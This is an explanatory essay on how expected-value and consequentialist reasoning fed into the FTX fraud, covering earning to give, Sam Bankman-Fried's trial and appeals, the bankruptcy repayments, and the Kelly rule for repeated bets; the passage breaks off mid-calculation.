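# How impact-maximising projects cause harm: FTX, expected-value reasoning and careers in AI

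## Expected value, consequentialism and effective altruism

Some people choose a career, found a company or give away a fortune by asking which option would do the most good, then pursue that option on the largest scale they can. This approach draws on consequentialism, an old family of moral theories, and on expected value, a simple idea from probability. Since about 2011, the effective altruism movement has promoted it. The movement's most notorious follower, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was making money in order to give it away as effectively as possible. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, collapsed in November 2022 in one of the largest frauds on record.

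The practice of pledging fortunes to charity outlived FTX, and the sums have grown. In November 2026 Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable AI models, went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is more than ten times the fortune Bankman-Fried had promised to donate, which the Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* puts at about $10.5 billion shortly before the collapse. By Kaplan's account, two of the Anthropic founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, spent a car ride as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

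### Judging acts by their consequences

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In the strict form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, an act is right if and only if its total good for everyone, minus the bad, is greater than that of any other available act. Utilitarianism is the version that counts total wellbeing. For a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong only because of its effects on people. Many other philosophers believe in moral constraints, which are rules, such as not stealing, that hold even when breaking them seems to produce more good.

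Nobody knows an act's consequences in advance, which complicates consequentialism. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes and the teenager dies. Alice did wrong if her act is judged by what happened, but right if it is judged by what she could reasonably have expected. Consequentialists who judge acts by reasonable expectations need some way to weigh outcomes that may not happen.

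The usual tool is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of ten lives, and so does one with a 20% chance of saving 50. These examples come from *Expected value* by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within effective altruism. People often reason this way without doing the arithmetic. For example, almost nobody would accept a free beer with a 1% chance of being poisoned.

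Now take a project with a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 500 units of harm:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−500) = 90 − 50 = +40

It looks well worth doing. Suppose, though, that its founder was a little too hopeful, and the true odds are 80% and 20%:

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−500) = 80 − 100 = −20

A modest error in the odds has changed the project's expected value from positive to negative. The project stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes one in six, and few founders could tell a 10% chance from a 20% one. The error matters so much because the possible harm is so large. If failure merely produced nothing, the project would be worth +90 at the hopeful odds and +80 at the true ones, so the founder's optimism would hardly matter. Much of the argument about impact-led risk is about whether people have mistaken a project that can do great harm for one that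 can only fail to do good.

### Two ways to use the theory

A theory of what makes acts right does not have to be a method for choosing them. Golfers do not compute forces before they swing, even though physics governs the flight of the ball. The encyclopedia uses this comparison to explain why Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, the founders of utilitarianism, never expected people to calculate total happiness before each decision. Utilitarians regularly argue that most people should not try, because they would miscalculate and do worse. 80,000 Hours similarly treats expected value as an ideal and warns that explicit estimates can be wildly wrong when the model behind them has errors or gaps.

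Naive consequentialists ignore that warning. They decide each act by their own direct estimate of its consequences, without settled rules or any correction for error or bias, so they will lie whenever that estimate favours lying.

Prudent consequentialists also ultimately judge by consequences, but in practice they follow rules such as honesty because calculating consequences directly is misleading. If their calculations favour a lie, they conclude that the calculations are probably wrong.

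Philosophers disagree about whether the prudent position is stable, because someone who follows a rule only for its good effects may break it when the expected benefit is large enough.

### Effective altruism and earning to give

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. Its best-known philosopher, William MacAskill of Oxford, co-founded 80,000 Hours in 2011. MacAskill (2017) defined the project in *Effective Altruism* as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer. MacAskill and Pummer added in their encyclopedia entry, *Effective altruism*, that the effective altruist does this without violating any side-constraints, or moral constraints. On this definition, the movement is not a branch of consequentialism, so a person who thinks theft is wrong whatever it achieves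 can join.

Critics reply that the definition shows little about how members actually reason. Advice to work in finance in order to donate money justifies a means by its end. The Prindle Institute's article calls this the same style of argument as utilitarianism, even though the argument does not oblige anyone to approve of stealing.

The finance advice is known as earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* now says that the job should be morally neutral or positive, and that donors typically give 20–50% of their salary to organisations they think are highly effective. Its main example is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google. On a salary of $250,000, he could live on $125,000 and give away the other $125,000, enough to pay nearly two charity chief executives at $65,000 each. Kaufman himself left Google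 in 2022 to work directly on early detection of pandemics, and now expects most of his impact to come from that work.

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) made the academic case for earning to give. In its example, a graduate, Sophie, can work for a charity on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and donate two thirds of it, which would pay for two charity workers. Donors can also give to whichever cause looks best and switch when their opinions change, while it is hard to move from a career in poverty relief to one in green technology. MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could fund two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and that half the good done in the graduate's own charity job would have happened anyway. On these guesses, earning to give does 40 times as much good as the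 charity job (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

MacAskill called these figures conservative. But the total is the product of three guesses, so an error in any one of them changes it proportionally. If the charity the graduate would work for is as good as those the donations would support, and nobody else would have done the job there, the factor of 40 falls to 2.

### Replaceability

The halving in that sum comes from replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work anyway. If Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity and the next candidate would save nine, then her taking the job saves one more life a week. By contrast, nearly all the good her donations do is additional, because whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably give very little to charity.

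The same reasoning can excuse harm. MacAskill argued that it is often better to donate from a higher-paid but morally controversial job, such as one in petrochemicals, than from a lower-paid innocuous one. Someone else would otherwise fill the petrochemical job, so if the donor causes no more pollution than that person would have, nobody is worse off and the people who receive the donations are better off. MacAskill excluded careers he called reprehensible, such as drug dealing. He also accepted that if the donor does add harm, the benefit must be much larger to justify it.

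80,000 Hours used a simple version of this argument in its early days, partly to defend taking potentially harmful jobs. It withdrew that version and apologised for it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Replaceability shows that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and as the article puts it, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm." An employer may also fail to fill the post at all. The top candidate may be far better at the job than the next one, which in a harmful job could mean far more harm. The person who would have taken the job does something else, which has its own effects. Most non-consequentialist moral theories also forbid harming someone even if somebody else was about to harm them anyway.

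This was a real retreat, seven years before FTX collapsed. It still left a case for earning to give, as long as the job itself does no harm. The organisation once featured Bankman-Fried on its earning-to-give page, and now cites him there as an example of the harm a high-earning career can do.

### Why altruists might take bigger risks

Most people sensibly dislike financial risk, because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. 80,000 Hours' early article *Salary or startup* estimated how much this matters for startup founders, using data that the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward gathered on thousands of venture-backed American startups. In two thirds of the firms, the founders' shares ended up worth less than $1 million. The average founding team still made $9.2 million, because about half of all the founders' gains came from the top 2% of firms. For someone with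 an ordinary dislike of risk, that gamble is worth about as much as a guaranteed $0.9 million, a tenth of its average payoff.

The article argued that this discount does not apply to donations. A tenth pair of shoes does its owner little good, but a tenth vaccine protects a tenth child. A donor can therefore treat a guaranteed gift of $1,000 as no better than a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000. This is risk neutrality, which means valuing a gamble at its expected value, however widely the outcomes vary. The article suggested that a Google engineer who gives $10,000 a year could instead found a company and pledge half of any proceeds above $10 million. The engineer would have to spend somewhat less if the company failed, but the chance of riches could make up for that, even after a discount for risk, and the expected donations would be far larger.

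80,000 Hours later turned this into general advice. An earlier text of *Be more ambitious*, which it shared on the movement's online forum, compared a guaranteed $10 million with a 2% chance of $10 billion. Someone spending the money on themselves would take the $10 million, but for someone giving it away, the 2% chance was "about 20 times higher impact", since 2% of $10 billion is $200 million. The same text cited Bankman-Fried as an example of a reader who had aimed high and become a billionaire.

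That comparison has a flaw that *Salary or startup* had already identified. Donors can be risk-neutral only while their gifts are small compared with everything else going to the cause, because larger gifts use up the best opportunities, and $10 billion is not small for most causes. 80,000 Hours now makes this point too, and adds that a donor's luck should not be tied to that of the cause's other donors. The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious*, drops the 2% example. It describes giving up a certain $2 million for a 20% chance of $20 million as reasonable, but doubts the wisdom of giving up a certain $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. This is a slightly unfair illustration of scale, since the smaller bet doubles the expected sum and the larger one leaves it unchanged.

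Much of the case for ambition still holds after these corrections. In research and entrepreneurship, a few successes account for a large share of the total good, so a person who considers only likely outcomes will miss most of what is at stake. Institutions also shy away from good long shots, because an official who backs five failures may lose their job, while one who backs a great success gets only some praise. 80,000 Hours cites a comparison in which the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates more failure in the medical research it funds than the US National Institutes of Health does, seemed to get better results.

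The argument has always applied only to upsides. The earlier text included advice to avoid most projects that could make the world much worse, but this came late and got less space than the reader's own savings, health and fallback plans. In the current text, the first step is to eliminate paths that might do significant harm, and the next is to aim high among the rest. The reasoning developed around people risking their own savings and working years, who at worst end up with nothing left to give. A company that holds other people's money can do much worse, because it can lose that money too.

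### Three questions

Arguments about FTX tend to run three questions together. Did this reasoning cause the harm? Is the reasoning mistaken? Is caution the remedy?

Whether a theory contributed to harm and whether it is true are separate questions. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, a forum post from the days after the collapse, argues that effective altruist ideas were part of what drove Bankman-Fried's risk-taking, but that their basic logic is still fairly sound. To test the causal claim, the post imagines a Bankman-Fried who never came to believe that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, and suggests that he would probably have donated his early trading profits. This is a guess about one person's mind, and even if correct it would not show that the belief is false, since a reckless person can cause a disaster by acting on a sound theory. Someone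 can also hold a bad theory and steal for unrelated reasons.

A verdict on the reasoning also does not settle what to do about it. If bad estimates caused the damage, the remedy may be better estimates, firm rules or a board with the power to say no. A general retreat from ambition would do harm too, because some charities would not be founded and some research would not be funded. One commenter under the post argued that FTX is a poor guide for altruists in other fields, because most attempts to do good fail with small losses and a few succeed on a huge scale, whereas a financial exchange does well until it collapses.

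The following sections cover, in order, what happened at FTX, the reasoning and how it can go wrong, and how far caution should guide people who build frontier AI companies, work for them or choose other kinds of careers.

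## The FTX fraud and the reasoning behind it

Bankman-Fried founded two companies that should have been kept separate. Alameda Research, which he started in 2017, traded cryptocurrency for its own profit. FTX, which he started in 2019, was an exchange where customers deposited dollars or coins, traded with one another, and paid FTX fees. An exchange like this has no need to invest its customers' deposits, and Bankman-Fried repeatedly promised that FTX kept them separate and never used them.

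### How the deposits reached Alameda

Alameda obtained FTX customers' dollars and cryptocurrency in different ways. In its early days FTX had no bank account, so customers wired dollars to accounts controlled by Alameda, which treated the money as its own. Alameda obtained the cryptocurrency through a change to FTX's software. Ordinary traders could borrow only against collateral, which the system sold if their losses grew too large. Bankman-Fried directed colleagues to alter the code so that Alameda could withdraw effectively unlimited amounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, which draws on the indictment, the trial evidence and public filings. At the time, he was telling customers and investors that Alameda had no privileged access.

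The department dates the scheme from 2019, the year FTX opened. In many early accounts, Bankman-Fried raided the deposits once, in a panic, to rescue Alameda. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, written within days of the collapse, named a bail-out loan as the trigger and suggested that without it Alameda would probably have failed anyway, with less harm to depositors. That may be right about the size of the loss, but the scheme ran for three years, most of them good for cryptocurrency, so it was more than a panicked rescue.

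Alameda invested customers' money in startups and real estate. Bankman-Fried also gave some of it to political candidates of both parties, more than $100 million according to prosecutors.

Then in 2022 interest rates rose and cryptocurrency prices crashed. Alameda's net asset value fell from $40 billion to $10 billion, according to *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the appeal. Alameda had borrowed heavily from professional lenders, who had agreed to take that risk, and it needed cash to repay them. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried on and off since 2018, testified that in June he told her to repay the loans by drawing on Alameda's credit line at FTX. She knew that the money ultimately came from FTX's customers, who had never agreed to lend Alameda anything.

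The remaining lenders wanted to see Alameda's books. Ellison said Bankman-Fried directed her to falsify the balance sheets, which hid about $10 billion that Alameda had borrowed from FTX customers (Godoy and Cohen, *Sam Bankman-Fried played by his own rules, Caroline Ellison testifies*). One version, which Ellison called dishonest, cut Alameda's stated liabilities from $15 billion to around $10 billion (BNN Bloomberg, 2023).

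### The run of November 2022

On 2 November 2022, the trade publication CoinDesk published a leaked Alameda balance sheet. Alameda seemed to rely heavily on FTT, a token that FTX had created (Fortune, 2024). FTT was an especially bad reserve asset because its price depended on confidence in FTX, so it would collapse just when customers wanted their deposits back.

Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its large holding of FTT. FTX customers rushed to withdraw, and Alameda's lenders recalled their loans. Gary Wang, FTX's technology chief, testified that Bankman-Fried falsely tweeted during this time that FTX was "fine". FTX halted withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

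The run on FTX exposed an existing shortfall in customer funds. A run can ruin an honest bank because banks lend out most of their deposits, but an exchange that keeps deposits in custody should be able to return them all.

Judge Lewis Kaplan, who presided over the trial, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for lenders to Alameda, the Associated Press reported, which comes to about $11 billion in total. The investors lost money for a somewhat different reason from the customers, as Bankman-Fried had given investors inflated figures for FTX's revenues and profits.

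### The trial and the appeals

Ellison, Wang and FTX's engineering chief, Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty and agreed to testify. In November 2023, after a month-long trial, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts, two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy. On 28 March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. Prosecutors had asked for 40 years and the defence for five to six, according to JURIST's *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years prison*.

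In February 2026 Bankman-Fried asked for a new trial, offering what he called new evidence from three witnesses. Kaplan refused on 28 April. White explains in *No new trial for Sam Bankman-Fried* that Bankman-Fried had known all three before the first trial, and that one of them, Singh, had testified at it. Bankman-Fried had tried to withdraw the request before the ruling so that he could file it again later, but Kaplan refused that too.

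Bankman-Fried's appeal failed on 12 June 2026. A three-judge panel called the government's evidence "conservatively stated, robust" and wrote that he had treated FTX as "his own personal piggy bank". The panel also upheld the forfeiture, although, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*, the judges had suggested at the November 2025 hearing that the sum might be unconstitutionally large.

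In September Bankman-Fried took the case to the Supreme Court. He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon, The Straits Times reported in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). He asked for a pardon after completion of sentence, an odd choice because it would restore rights such as voting but not release him any sooner, as White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*. Trump has twice said that he will not pardon him.

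### The evidence on motive

To convict Bankman-Fried of fraud, the jury had to find that he intended to deceive, but it did not have to decide why. The verdict therefore does not settle whether he stole because of his theory of doing good, and most of the evidence on that question comes from people with a stake in the answer.

Ellison gave the most direct testimony. She said Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought the only moral rule that mattered was whatever maximised utility. Rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into that framework. InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like 'don't lie'* has a fuller version of her answer, in which she said he knew that utilitarians have ways of justifying such rules but believed those justifications did not work. By her account, then, he had considered prudent consequentialism and rejected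 it, which makes him a more troubling example than someone who had never heard the case for rules.

Ellison had good reason to shape her story, though. She was awaiting sentence, and according to an editor's note to The Ringer's *Caroline Ellison Was Supposed to Shock the SBF Trial* (2023), Kaplan later cited her "very very substantial cooperation" when he gave her two years. An account in which her boss's philosophy slowly wore down her conscience is also more sympathetic than one in which she acted out of greed or fear. The defence told jurors to ask whether the cooperating witnesses were putting a sinister gloss on decisions they had once agreed with.

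Caroline Ellison's testimony is best as evidence about herself. She said Bankman-Fried's outlook made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time" (Katersky, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*). When she joined Alameda, she would not have believed that she would one day send false balance sheets to lenders. Yet she described a "constant state of dread" over the customers' money, and wrote to Bankman-Fried during the run that it felt great "to get it over with one way or another". The philosophy seems to have made it easier for her to go along with the wrongdoing, even though she still believed it was wrong.

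Alameda's bribe to a Chinese official is the episode that looks most like impact arithmetic. Alameda had about $1 billion stuck on two Chinese exchanges, Ellison said. It first tried to recover the money by opening accounts with other people's identity documents and deliberately losing trades to them. When that failed, it paid the official $150 million, as Weiss (2023) describes in *Caroline Ellison's latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried over the bribe, but the charge never came to trial. If all that counts is the balance of gains and losses, spending $150 million to recover $1 billion is a bargain, and only a rule would forbid it.

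Nearly all the evidence about Bankman-Fried's conduct is consistent with both altruism and selfishness. For someone who intends to give his profits away, maximising impact and maximising profit lead to the same acts, and a crook with no philosophy would have made the same expected-value calculations. The evidence about power is just as ambiguous. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president of the United States, and prosecutors said he stole to expand his own influence. But both a selfish man and an altruist who trusted his own judgment would want the presidency.

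Bankman-Fried's interviews from before the collapse avoid some of these problems, because he did not yet have a crime to explain away. He told students at a Stanford effective altruism event that anyone who thought their plan for making money had better than a 30% chance of success was "almost certainly not being ambitious enough". He said that a donor with the right strategy should expect, more often than not, to end up giving nothing, and that "there's no special virtue associated with having at least some impact". On the 80,000 Hours podcast he estimated that there were good uses for at least $100 billion. He gave this as his reason for starting FTX when Alameda was already succeeding, saying "there's no reason to stop at just doing well".

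The interviews are strong evidence that Sam Bankman-Fried held the theory of risk he claimed to hold, and that he used it to explain his largest business decision, but they are weak evidence of how he reasoned about theft. In every example, the worst result is a failed startup and no donation. Nobody asked him what to do if the worst result was losing $8 billion of other people's savings. The closest he came to answering that was in 2022, when he told an interviewer he would take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it.

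Within days of the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried seemed to disown the ethics he had professed. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist, asked him in a direct message whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". He replied "Yeah", adding that this was not all of it, "but it's a lot". He also described a "dumb game" in which Westerners say the right things so that everyone likes them. Futurism took this as an admission that his goal of getting rich to save the world had been a pose.

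That reading may be hasty, because Piper asked about ethics, which covers both an altruistic goal and the rules about how to pursue it. The messages contradict Ellison if Bankman-Fried's altruism was the front. They support her if the front was his public respect for rules, since she said he privately thought the rules had no justification. The exchange alone doesn't show which he meant.

It is also unclear how candid Bankman-Fried was in these messages. He later said that he had thought he was talking to a friend and had not meant them for publication, which would make them more believable. But at some point between the bankruptcy and his indictment in December, he wrote a plan to rebuild his reputation that included "a large PR push", coming out as a Republican on Tucker Carlson's show and "radical honesty on Twitter". *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a post on the effective altruism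 forum, pointed out soon after the messages appeared that he was admitting to having lied in past interviews for publicity, and that much of the new interview looked like more of the same. His statements after the collapse deserve little weight in either direction.

Judge Kaplan, who had watched Bankman-Fried testify, concluded that he repeatedly committed perjury. "He knew it was wrong. He knew it was criminal," Kaplan said at sentencing. He added that Bankman-Fried regretted only "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught", as quoted in No BS Bitcoin's *Sam Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for Fraud*. These findings rule out mere carelessness, but they are weaker evidence about his motive, because a man can know that an act is criminal and still think it is for the best. The remark about a bet fits someone who multiplied the penalty for breaking the law by the chance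 of being caught, but it also fits most deliberate fraudsters.

Overconfidence and a lack of oversight could also explain the fraud without philosophy. Even at trial, Bankman-Fried maintained that his investments were sound and that customers would get their money back. If he believed this when he took the money, he was making a mistake common among embezzlers, who often think of themselves as borrowing. FTX also had no strong board or independent finance chief to keep him from taking the deposits. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) reports that John J. Ray III, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had previously cleaned up after Enron, called the company's mismanagement the worst he had ever seen. The movement Bankman-Fried donated to did not restrain him either, although some of its leaders had heard complaints about his conduct at Alameda years before.

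Other cryptocurrency firms also misled their customers in these years, without any altruistic theory behind it. Alex Mashinsky, the founder of the lender Celsius, admitted defrauding customers with false assurances and manipulating the price of the company's own token, and was sentenced to 12 years in prison. Celsius resembled FTX closely enough to show that greed, a boom and a lack of supervision can produce this kind of collapse by themselves.

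Still, the ordinary explanations do not account for Bankman-Fried's detailed reasoning about risk, which he set out in public well before he needed an excuse, or for Ellison's account of its effect on her. There is also some evidence that he was sincere. In 2018, while Alameda was borrowing at 50% interest in order to trade, it reportedly gave away much or all of its yearly profit, which would be strange for a purely selfish firm. Most likely he did believe the theory, and it made very large risks look admirable and removed one reason not to take the deposits. Vanity and the lack of controls explain much of the rest. Nobody can say with confidence whether he would have stolen without the theory.

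### "The customers got their money back"

Bankman-Fried's main defence since his conviction has been that FTX was never insolvent. He says that it had more assets than liabilities before, during and after the bankruptcy, and that a sudden wave of withdrawals left it short of cash. Much of what he bought with the deposits turned out to be valuable, and the bankruptcy estate has paid most customers more than 100% of what it calculated they had lost. If this made taking the deposits harmless, FTX would be a poor example of harm from expected-value reasoning, and might even have been a successful bet.

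In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person who uses a material lie to get someone's money commits fraud, whether or not he means to leave the victim poorer. The judges who heard Bankman-Fried's appeal applied this ruling and wrote that customers were defrauded as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted by ABC News in *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). They also wrote that whether the assets later rose in value was "irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud".

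Sam Bankman-Fried's Supreme Court petition makes a narrower and better argument. His lawyer Jeffrey Fisher told CNN that if losses do not matter to the charge, prosecutors should not have shown the jury evidence of losses while the defence could not show that customers would be repaid (quoted in Slashdot, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction*, 2026). The appeal court had already rejected this argument, partly because it thought the bankruptcies were closely connected to the proof of fraudulent intent. The argument is about whether the trial was fair, and even if it succeeds, it would not make taking the deposits acceptable.

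The figure of more than 100% depends on how the estate valued claims. Bankruptcy law fixes each claim at its dollar value on the day of filing, 11 November 2022, when cryptocurrency prices were near their lowest point in two years. The plan that the bankruptcy court approved in October 2024 gave customers with claims of up to $50,000, the great majority, about 119% of that value. A customer who had one bitcoin at FTX had a claim of just under $17,000 and was due about $20,000. If FTX had kept the coin, it would have been worth more than $60,000 when the court approved the plan, about three times as much. The first payments did not arrive until February 2025.

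The estate could pay this much partly because FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic before the collapse. The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. They would be worth many times more at the price of Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing, so Bankman-Fried's supporters can fairly say that he picked one of the best investments of the decade.

Bankman-Fried made the investment with money he had promised not to touch, and its success does not make up for that, partly because the outcome depended on luck. Most consequentialists judge acts by what a person could reasonably expect, so they have to ask how the bet looked when he made it. Alameda was buying stakes in startups that it could not sell quickly, using deposits that customers could demand at any moment. Kaplan made a similar point at sentencing when he said that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins should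 not get a lighter sentence for paying back what he stole.

There is also the matter of who carries the risk. Suppose an exchange secretly takes $100 from a customer and stakes it on a fair coin toss that pays either $200 or nothing. On average the toss neither creates nor destroys any money. But when the exchange wins, it returns the customer's $100 and keeps the other $100, and when it loses, the customer gets nothing:

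Customer's expected value: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = $50

Exchange's expected value: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = $50

The customer began with $100 and now holds something worth $50, while the exchange has gained the other $50 from nothing. A person in the exchange's position will be attracted to many gambles that have zero or negative value overall, because somebody else pays for the losses. FTX's customers eventually received some of the gains only because Bankman-Fried lost control of the company and a bankruptcy team sold the investments on their behalf.

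His calculation would also have to include harms that a dollar total leaves out. The prosecutor Damian Williams said that some victims lost their life savings overnight. Even the first repayments took more than two years to arrive, and someone who couldn't buy a house or went into debt while waiting would still have been harmed after being repaid.

### The charities

FTX's collapse also hurt the people Bankman-Fried meant to help. His foundation's FTX Future Fund, which funded work on humanity's long-term prospects, such as AI safety and pandemic prevention, opened in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September. On 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy, its whole staff resigned, along with MacAskill, who had advised it. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

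FTX customers had a claim against the bankruptcy estate, but most grantees still waiting for payment had only a promise, and some had already hired people or left jobs because of it. Grantees who had been paid risked having to return the money, because a bankruptcy estate can demand back payments that the failed company made with money it owed to others. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of 80,000 Hours, agreed to return $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

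## Repeated large bets and the risk of ruin

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society as a whole. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried replied. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play it and keep on playing, double or nothing (Cowen 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*).

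Bankman-Fried accepted the game on the condition that the two Earths never interact. Otherwise, people from the first might have settled the second anyway, in which case the copy would add less than a whole Earth's value. Cowen objected that repeated play leads to "nonexistence". Bankman-Fried replied that this wasn't inevitable, and that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

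Both men were right about the arithmetic. One round multiplies the expected value of the world by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. Over ten rounds:

Expected value: 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times the starting value

Chance that anything survives: 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.12%

Value if it survives: 2¹⁰ = 1,024 Earths

The 22% gain comes entirely from the chance of about one in 840 that the player wins every round. After a hundred rounds the expected value is more than seven times its starting value, but the chance that anything is left is less than one in 10²⁹. A player who maximises expected value also has no reason to stop, because one more round always increases it. If he never stops, he is certain to destroy everything.

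If 10,000 people each staked their whole fortune on each of ten such rounds, about 12 would end up with 1,024 times their original wealth and the rest would have nothing. Bankman-Fried expected something like this. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2022 that people trying to help the world would be over-represented "amongst the most and maybe least successful". The trouble is that interviewers talk to the winners, so the public hears less about the people who lost everything.

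He seems to have held this view in private too. Ellison testified that he called himself "truly risk neutral" and would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it "more than twice as good", according to The Block's *Inside the trial*. If heads made the world exactly twice as good, flipping a fair coin would leave the expected value unchanged, and a risk-neutral person would be indifferent. Michigan Public (2023) reported that she also recalled a $10 million version of the bet and said he ran his businesses the same way. In late 2021 she warned him against having Alameda borrow $3 billion to invest in startups. He went ahead, and unveiled FTX Ventures in the same month as the Cowen interview, according to Weiss (2023).

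At sentencing, Judge Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life" (Blockworks, *SBF’s ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*). A thought experiment is weak evidence of how someone will treat real customers, but the startup loans are stronger evidence because they actually happened.

### The Kelly rule

Cowen's game is all or nothing, but most gamblers can choose their stake. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake on a favourable bet that can be repeated.

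Take a bet at even odds, which pays as much as the gambler stakes with probability p and otherwise loses the stake. The gambler stakes a fraction f of their money each time. A win multiplies their money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds the share of wins settles close to p, so the logarithm of their money grows each round by about

g(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

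Growth is fastest where the slope of g is zero:

p ÷ (1 + f) = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1

With a 75% chance of winning, the gambler should stake half their money. With a 51% chance, they should stake 2%. After 1,000 rounds at 51%, different stakes lead to very different results:

| Share of money staked each round | Median outcome | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Kelly) | 1.22 times the start | 1.49 times |
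| 4% | unchanged | 2.2 times |
| 10% | 0.05 times | 7.4 times |
| 100% | nothing | about 400 million times |

When gamblers stake 10% on each bet, every bet still favours them, but the typical gambler loses 95% of their money because it takes more than a 10% gain to undo a 10% loss. Average wealth rises only because a few gamblers are extremely lucky.

Kelly's rule assumes that the bets are numerous and independent, and that the gambler knows the odds, stops when the money runs out and cares about the result they are almost sure to get. Constantin argues in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that Bankman-Fried misunderstood where the rule comes from. In a 2020 Twitter thread, Bankman-Fried treated it as advice for people whose happiness rises with the logarithm of their wealth. He said he would bet more because he meant to donate his money, which made its value to him closer to linear. Under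 Kelly's rule, someone with $100,000 who is offered a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times their stake should bet $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would bet about $50,000.

Constantin is right that the logarithm in Kelly's rule is there because repeated bets multiply together, not as a matter of taste. As she acknowledges, this does not refute Bankman-Fried, because someone who wants the highest average should ignore Kelly and stake everything. A LessWrong post, *On Kelly and altruism*, explains that Kelly's rule makes a gambler almost certain to end up richer than anyone who takes the same bets at other sizes, but does not maximise the expected value of anything except the logarithm of money. Whether to go by the median or the average column depends on what one cares about, which Kelly's mathematics does not determine.

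Ruin can still be a bad bet for someone who cares only about the average. Suppose a trading firm owns $1 billion and will earn another $2 billion over the next decade if it stays in business, and that extra capital would not raise those earnings. If it stakes everything on a 51% coin flip, it either gains $1 billion or loses $3 billion:

0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 3 = −$0.96 billion

Bankman-Fried knew this and gave it in the thread as his reason for not betting the whole $100,000: "if you bet $100k and lose, you can never bet again." Unchained's trial coverage describes a memo he wrote in September 2022 about possibly closing Alameda. He estimated that Alameda's failure to hedge enough, meaning to hold positions that would gain if the market fell, had cost more in expected value than all the money it had ever made or ever would, so by his own standard its risks were too large.

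### How much a donor can safely bet

Bankman-Fried justified departing from Kelly by arguing that altruistic money barely loses value as it grows. The world's problems run into the trillions of dollars, he reasoned, so even a billionaire's gifts are tiny by comparison. *On Kelly and altruism* identifies his likely mistake as comparing the gifts with the size of the problem. How quickly extra money loses value depends instead on the donor's share of all the money going to the cause, as *Salary or startup* had warned.

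To see why, value a cause's total funds by their logarithm, so that every doubling does the same amount of good. This is only an assumption, but a reasonable one if donors fund the best projects first. Let the cause have 1,000 units of money in all, and offer one of its donors a 51% chance of doubling their contribution and a 49% chance of losing it. For a donor who supplies 1 unit, the expected change in value is

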